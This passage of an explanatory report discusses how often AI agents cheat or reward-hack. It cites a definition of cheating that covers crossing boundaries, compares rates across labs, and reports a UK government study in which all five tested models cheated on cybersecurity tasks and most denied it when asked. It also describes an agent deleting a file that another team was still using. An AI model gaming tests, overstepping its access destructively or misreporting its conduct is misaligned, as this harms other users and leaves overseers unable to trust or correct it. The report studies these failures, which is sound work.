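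Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly than this report defines reward hacking. Its definition includes crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. A careless agent could do this without trying to exploit a score.

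These rates describe finished products, each the result of many decisions about data, rewards and safeguards, so they cannot show whether GPT-6.2 Astra cheats rarely because OpenAI restricted its rewards, corrected them or later trained the model to stop cheating. Isolating the effect of the restriction would again require comparing two versions of one model that differ only in that restriction.

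A low rate may also depend on the tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models cheated in cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, and that most did not admit it when asked.
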